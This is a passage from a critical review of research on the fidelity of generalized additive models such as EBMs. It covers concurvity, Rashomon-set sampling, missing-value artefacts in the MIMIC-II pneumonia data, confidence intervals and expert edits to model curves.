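Doctors' decisions at 175 or 225 could not have caused the false features, because the new outcomes came from a smooth curve with no threshold. The preprint describes the same behaviour for the PFratio, with a false jump at 210 and a false drop at 75. Chang and colleagues present this as a case of inductive bias shaping a graph regardless of the true pattern. They don't apply the result to their own reading of blood pressure, though it shows that a tree-based GAM can produce features in the same places without any treatment effect. Treatment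 may still partly explain the real dips, but their presence in the EBM and XGB graphs is poor evidence for that. Anyone defending the explanation would have to show at least that the real dips are larger than the simulated ones.

Repeating the simulation with fresh outcomes would help find the cause of the jump at 225. If the jump came back every time, it would have to come from the algorithm and the arrangement of the input data. If it moved around, the trees would have been fitting chance patterns among the few patients with very high pressure. The PFratio drop at 332, which comes from filled-in values, doesn't share this weakness.

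EBM's developers have since come to suspect that some of its jaggedness is an artefact of training. In *Some hyperparameter questions*, a GitHub discussion, one of them writes that purely cyclic training overfitted some variables and underfitted others, and that late overfitting seems to have made curves rougher than they should have been. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the software has smoothed its curves by default since February 2024. Training now starts with rounds that split the data at random points, which produce a smooth initial curve before the ordinary search for sharp changes begins.

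InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* shows an EBM recovering known curves, including a cosine and a square wave, from 50,000 artificial records. The developers used 5,000 smoothing rounds, ten times the default for regression, and added a further penalty. They knew that many of the curves were smooth, which a user with hospital data doesn't know. The tuning advice in InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* also depends on the shape of the data, since trees with three leaves often suit variables with many sharp transitions and trees with two tend to suit smooth ones. Such settings can reduce false jumps, but choosing them requires some idea of what the true curve looks like.

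### Whether accuracy is a guide to fidelity

In practice, people choose a model by its accuracy on test data and then read its graphs. In the preprint, Chang and colleagues used the semi-synthetic data to check how often this goes wrong, comparing each model's rank on AUC with its rank on fidelity. The two ranks can differ because variables are correlated. For example, with logistic regression as the generator, so that every true curve was a straight line, FLAM could rank first on AUC but sixth on fidelity.

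The 2021 version has a single number for how far a model's fidelity lags behind its accuracy. Spline has the largest gap, 1.22, and EBM's is 0.47. A good AUC is therefore a less reliable sign of a faithful graph for Spline than for EBM. Spline was also among the worst in the preprint, so this finding doesn't seem to depend on the exact measure. FLAM's result does depend on it, since FLAM was one of the two worst models in the preprint and close to the best in 2021, after the measure had changed.

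### Adding up the ranks again

Chang and colleagues bring their results together by ranking the models on six criteria. These are accuracy, feature density, bias on real data, worst-case fidelity on semi-synthetic data, the gap between accuracy and fidelity, and the ability to reveal anomalies in the data. The sum of a model's ranks gives its overall position, with lower sums being better. The order changes if one leaves out density and anomalies:

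| Criteria counted | EBM | XGB | FLAM | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 12.5 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Without density and anomalies | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 15 |

There is a good case for leaving them out when the question is whether a curve is true. Density is useful to an auditor but is not a form of fidelity. The anomaly criterion rewards models for showing abrupt features such as the drop at 332, and the blood-pressure simulation shows that the same models also invent them. The fidelity scores hardly penalise such inventions, because they weight each part of a curve by its number of records. If a false jump put the curve off by 1 for 50 of the 24,508 patients in MIMIC-II, it would add only 0.002 to the average distance. (Spline's wild extrapolations benefit from the same leniency.)

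When these four models are ranked on the two fidelity criteria alone, XGB and FLAM total 3 points each and EBM and Spline total 7 each, with lower totals better. EBM's first place in the full table therefore depends heavily on what the paper counts as trustworthy. Density may well be worth counting in an audit for hidden bias, and EBM is then a reasonable choice. The same measurements favor XGB or FLAM if the goal is the curve closest to the truth.

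The results also don't support grouping models by whether they use trees. FLAM uses no trees and is among the most faithful models. EBM-BF is made entirely of trees, but its average worst-case fidelity is 22.8, well below Spline's. XGB does well on nearly everything, so recommending it specifically would have been sounder.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover small datasets. The models could well rank differently on those. On Breast, one of the two smallest datasets they used, plain logistic regression had the best worst-case fidelity of any model, at 42.5.

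The other limit they state is that only pygam's results represent splines. According to the preprint, mgcv failed on Breast and Churn because of numerical problems when predictions came too close to 0 or 1. That could justify leaving mgcv out on those two datasets, but they could still have reported its curves on the other eight. The omission matters because a spline's behaviour depends heavily on how strongly the software penalises bending. The preprint describes using validation data to choose the penalties for FLAM and logistic regression, but for Spline it lists only the number of basis functions and a cap on iterations. Some of Spline's overshooting may come from those settings, so its low rank is weak evidence against smooth GAMs fitted with other software.

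## Later work on why the curves differ and how to check them

Chang and colleagues showed by experiment that equally accurate GAMs can produce different curves, and they left the theory to future work. Later researchers have described how an effect can move from one variable to another, and have built tools for checking whether a feature of a curve depends on the choice of model, the sample or the handling of missing data.

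### How an effect moves between variables

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue for restraint in calling GAMs interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. One of their main reasons is concurvity, which exists when a sum of functions of the other variables approximates some function of variable $x_i$:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

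Two variables can have concurvity even if their ordinary correlation is zero, because the functions can be curved. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the first variable is a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero and the second is its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second exactly.

Under concurvity, a modeller can pick any number $\Delta$, add $\Delta h_i$ to one curve and subtract the matching functions from the others:

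$$\sum_d f_d(x_d) \approx \big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i}\big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big].$$

Caruana's split of $10x$ into $100x$ and $-90x$ is the case where $h$ is a straight line, the columns are identical and $\Delta$ is 90.

If the match is only approximate, the move reduces accuracy somewhat. The mismatch is $e = h_i(x_i) - \sum_{j\neq i} h_j(x_j)$. The move changes each prediction by $\Delta e$, which raises the expected squared error by $\Delta^2 E[e^2]$ if the original curves were the best-fitting ones. Moving half of an effect therefore raises the error by only a quarter as much as moving all of it.

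Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on seven variables, in which the outcome is

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}.$$

$X_5$ is $X_3^2$ plus a little noise, so $X_3^6$ can stand in for $X_5^3$. They trained GAMs on different subsets of the variables. The root mean square error on test data was 0.528 with $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and 0.539 with $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_6$, a gap about as large as the standard deviation between their five runs. The gap would be smaller with perfectly fitted curves. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in $Y$ and 0.05 in $X_5$, so replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raises the lowest possible error from 0.5 to only about 0.5025. One model shows an effect of $X_5$ and the other an effect of $X_3$, and it would take a very large test set to tell them apart.

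The EBM trains its curves in turn, or round-robin, which settles on one of many possible ways to divide an effect among the variables but doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses EBMs to find certain storm clouds in satellite images, overstates what round-robin training does when it describes it as a way to make each curve show its variable's independent relationship with the outcome.

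### Neural GAMs and a penalty on correlated curves

The next GAMs Caruana and his co-authors worked on had different inductive biases. The Neural Additive Model (2021), which Caruana and Lengerich helped develop, uses a small neural network for each variable and trains all the networks together. Its designers added special units to help it fit jagged curves, but Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary units seem to work better in practice. NODE-GAM (2022), by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, keeps decision trees but softens their splits, so that gradient descent can train all the trees at once and learn how sharp each step should be.

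Training everything at once also changes how a model divides an effect between related variables. In a Neural Additive Model, unlike an EBM, this division can depend on the random starting weights. Siems and colleagues trained 60 Neural Additive Models on California house prices, changing only the starting weights. The importance of strongly correlated variables, such as longitude and latitude, varied widely between runs. The curves for population and number of households showed sizeable effects that largely cancelled each other out.

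Their remedy is to penalise correlation between the curves. For $p$ variables, the penalty is the average absolute correlation over all pairs,

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\big|,$$

and training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda R_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a model that gradient descent can train, which rules out the standard EBM. On the house prices it cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the importances more consistent between runs. It also raised the test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, which is a substantial price, although Siems and colleagues describe the accuracy as still high. On Adult, the curves were nearly uncorrelated without any penalty.

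Zhang and colleagues object that a stable answer need not be the right one. With two identical columns, the penalty pushes the whole effect into one of them, and the choice is arbitrary. Siems and colleagues found this too, but when the columns had a correlation of 0.9 and only the first affected the outcome, training picked the first more often. A second objection is that correlation measures only straight-line dependence. When Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on a function of two correlated variables, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a non-linear way.

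Another drawback for an audit is that, if race and neighbourhood carry much the same information, the penalty may put the effect into neighbourhood and leave the curve for race flat, as a sparse model can. Siems and colleagues note that their penalty doesn't directly enforce sparsity, and they leave its effect on fairness to future work.

### Sampling many good models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best compromise at present is to give experts several good models to choose from. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to do this by approximating the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss is close to the best achievable. In most of the paper's experiments, "close" means within 1%.

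Their GAMs divide each variable into bins and give each bin a weight, so a whole model is a list of weights $\omega$. With the bins fixed, the loss $L$ is bowl-shaped. Near its lowest point $\omega^*$ it is approximately

$$L(\omega) \approx L(\omega^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \omega^*)^\top H (\omega - \omega^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The models below any given loss therefore fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. It is long in directions where the loss hardly changes, such as trading an effect between two correlated variables. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid and enlarge it as far as they can while keeping nearly all of it inside the true Rashomon set. This took about seven minutes on MIMIC-II, and drawing models from the finished ellipsoid is easy.

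An auditor could use the ellipsoid to find the smallest and largest importance that race has in any good model. If the smallest is near zero and the largest is not, a flat curve in one model is weak evidence that race doesn't matter. On MIMIC-II, the PFratio (the measure of lung function), age and a score for consciousness stayed relatively important even in the models that relied on them least. Retraining on resampled data was a poor substitute for the ellipsoid, because the resulting models were often too similar to show the full range.

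"Sparse" means something different here than in Chang and colleagues' warning about EBM-BF, where it refers to using few variables. Zhong and colleagues add the same penalty for each step in a curve, however large the step, so a sparse model has few steps but can still use every variable. A variable drops out only when its curve loses all its steps.

Zhong and colleagues also re-examined the sudden dip in the PFratio curve, which Chang and colleagues had traced to missing measurements filled in with the mean. In a sample of 10,000 good models, 7,012 had a downward jump near 330, while some of the others had an upward one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the direction varies because the bin there holds very few patients, about three of the 24,508.

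Three patients could easily produce this result. If a model gave each of them only a 5% chance of the outcome that occurred, the average loss would rise by at most about 0.0004, while a 1% tolerance on this dataset allows a rise of roughly 0.003. The weight of such a bin can therefore take almost any value. The 70% figure also depends on the tolerance and on how the ellipsoid represents the set, so it is not the probability that the dip is real.

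But a bin of three patients does not fit the missing-data explanation. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which Caruana co-wrote, reports that 60% of MIMIC-II patients had no PFratio measurement and were given the mean. That puts about 14,700 of the dataset's 24,508 patients at a single value. If the bin had contained them, reversing the dip would have greatly increased the loss, and no good model could have shown an upward jump. Zhong and colleagues may have handled the missing values differently, or the filled-in value may have fallen into a neighbouring bin.

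The papers don't settle the matter, although Zhi Chen and Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both. Zhong and colleagues list the same numbers of patients and variables as Chang and colleagues but don't say how they treated missing values. The other two papers give different means, 332 and 323.6. Counting the records at each value in the file that Zhong and colleagues used would resolve the conflict. Until someone counts them, the sampled models are not good evidence against the original explanation of the dip.

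### Finding flaws in the data

Chen and colleagues built an automatic check for the problem seen in the PFratio case. Filling in missing values with the mean leaves the mean unchanged, so the bin to inspect is the one that contains it. The program measures how sharply the curve bends at every bin, marks about 5% of bins as outliers, and flags the variable if the bin containing the mean is one of them. On MIMIC-II it flagged four of the 13 continuous variables, compared with fewer than one expected if the outliers were spread at random. The check also revealed a spike in the heart-rate curve that the researchers had overlooked.

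More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can be worse. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements. Most of the missing PFratio values were probably near 1,000, a healthy result, but both methods filled in much lower numbers. This lowered the predicted risk for patients with truly poor lung function. The distortion covered a wide range of the curve (0 to 800), which made it harder to notice than a single spike.

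### Confidence intervals

An interval around a curve deals with another kind of doubt. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, ask how much a prediction would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. The usual method, the bootstrap, retrains an EBM on many random resamples of the records. Fang and colleagues instead modify the EBM so that it averages its trees rather than adding them up. With enough rounds, the height of each curve then approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes, $r(x)^\top y$. If the noise in each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, a 95% interval is

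$$\hat f(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma\,\lVert r(x) \rVert.$$

Some versions of the method shrink the curves, and both the curve and the interval then need rescaling.

In simulations with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 variables, their 95% intervals covered the target about 95% of the time, while bootstrap intervals from ordinary EBMs covered it 29% to 51% of the time. The comparison is probably unfair to the bootstrap, because the reported coverage rates are consistent with scoring the intervals against individual noisy outcomes, which a bootstrap interval for the average outcome isn't meant to contain. Most of the EBM's error was probably noise that no model can remove, since it rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 as the number of variables quadrupled. The EBM had the lower error in all of these simulations.

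The theory assumes that the true curves have no jumps, so it doesn't cover the sharp drop in the PFratio curve, where a reader would most want an interval. It also assumes that no variable is a near-copy of another. It doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, which all ten datasets in the KDD paper have.

Even a perfect interval of this kind would not show whether another algorithm would produce a different curve. If refitted on a new sample, EBM and EBM-BF would each divide an effect between two related columns much as before, so both could have narrow intervals even if their curves for the weaker column differed.

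This matters for how Caruana's group interprets jumps in medical data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) searches EBM curves for jumps and reversals that might come from doctors' treatment thresholds. To test a jump, the researchers replace it with a straight line and measure how much worse the curve explains the observed outcomes. They acknowledge that some jumps may reflect sparse data and rely on 100 bootstrap rounds to expose these. But every round uses the same kind of trees, so a jump that the algorithm tends to produce could recur across rounds. They also say that their GAMs allow curves of any shape "without any implicit preferences", which seems to conflict with the KDD paper that Lengerich and Caruana co-wrote.

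Lengerich and colleagues' best evidence comes from treatment records. In all three versions of the MIMIC data, the risk of death falls once blood sodium passes 150 milliequivalents per litre, and in the newest version this coincides with more use of water and electrolyte treatment. Use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 milligrams per decilitre. Chang and colleagues had no such evidence for the blood-pressure dips, and Lengerich and colleagues' treatment case studies do not cover them.

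### When experts correct a curve

A GAM's curves may not make sense to an expert, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes of EBMs with interaction terms. One response is to edit the curve, and Chen and colleagues give a good example of when to do so from the pneumonia data. Hospitals had left out 91% of heart rates, mostly because they were normal, and the dataset recorded the missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so the EBM filled the gap from the abnormal rates on either side and added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for a normal heart rate. The researchers lowered that part of the curve to its level for patients coded as zero. No such edit can repair the PFratio curve, because healthy patients with a filled-in value and sicker patients with a measured one have the same PFratio in the data.

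Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) made much larger changes in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Their EBM predicts where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites. The model lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater should raise it. They traced this to 21 training sites, of which only two had slid. They then replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river with shapes that agree with physics, and also changed parts of the interaction terms.

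After the edits, accuracy on the test data fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to the river, the original model correctly predicted no sliding and the edited model did not, but Hsiao and colleagues prefer how the edited model reached its prediction. They suspect that a missing variable, such as soil type, explains the odd curves. This seems likely because about 42% of all sites slid, so if sites were independent, two or fewer slides among 21 sites would happen by chance only about once in 700 times. Neighbouring sites are not independent, which weakens the argument.

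The groundwater curve may then be faithful to the data, like the asthma curve. The edited version represents a claim about physics. Predictions for a different earthquake would show whether the edit is useful, but Hsiao and colleagues tested it only on Christchurch.

Concurvity makes any edit to a single curve risky. If a model has split an effect of $10x$ into $100x$ and $-90x$, deleting the second curve because it looks wrong leaves the effect exaggerated tenfold. The same problem affects Caruana's advice to train with race in the data and delete its curve afterwards, because the remaining curves were fitted alongside the deleted one. Zhong and colleagues' method avoids some of this by adjusting all the curves together. On a diabetes dataset, it took 0.04 seconds to find a model within the 1% tolerance whose blood-pressure curve never rises. They also tried two specific reshapings that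 removed a jump at 60, but neither was possible within the tolerance. For one of them, the closest acceptable model still had a small jump there.
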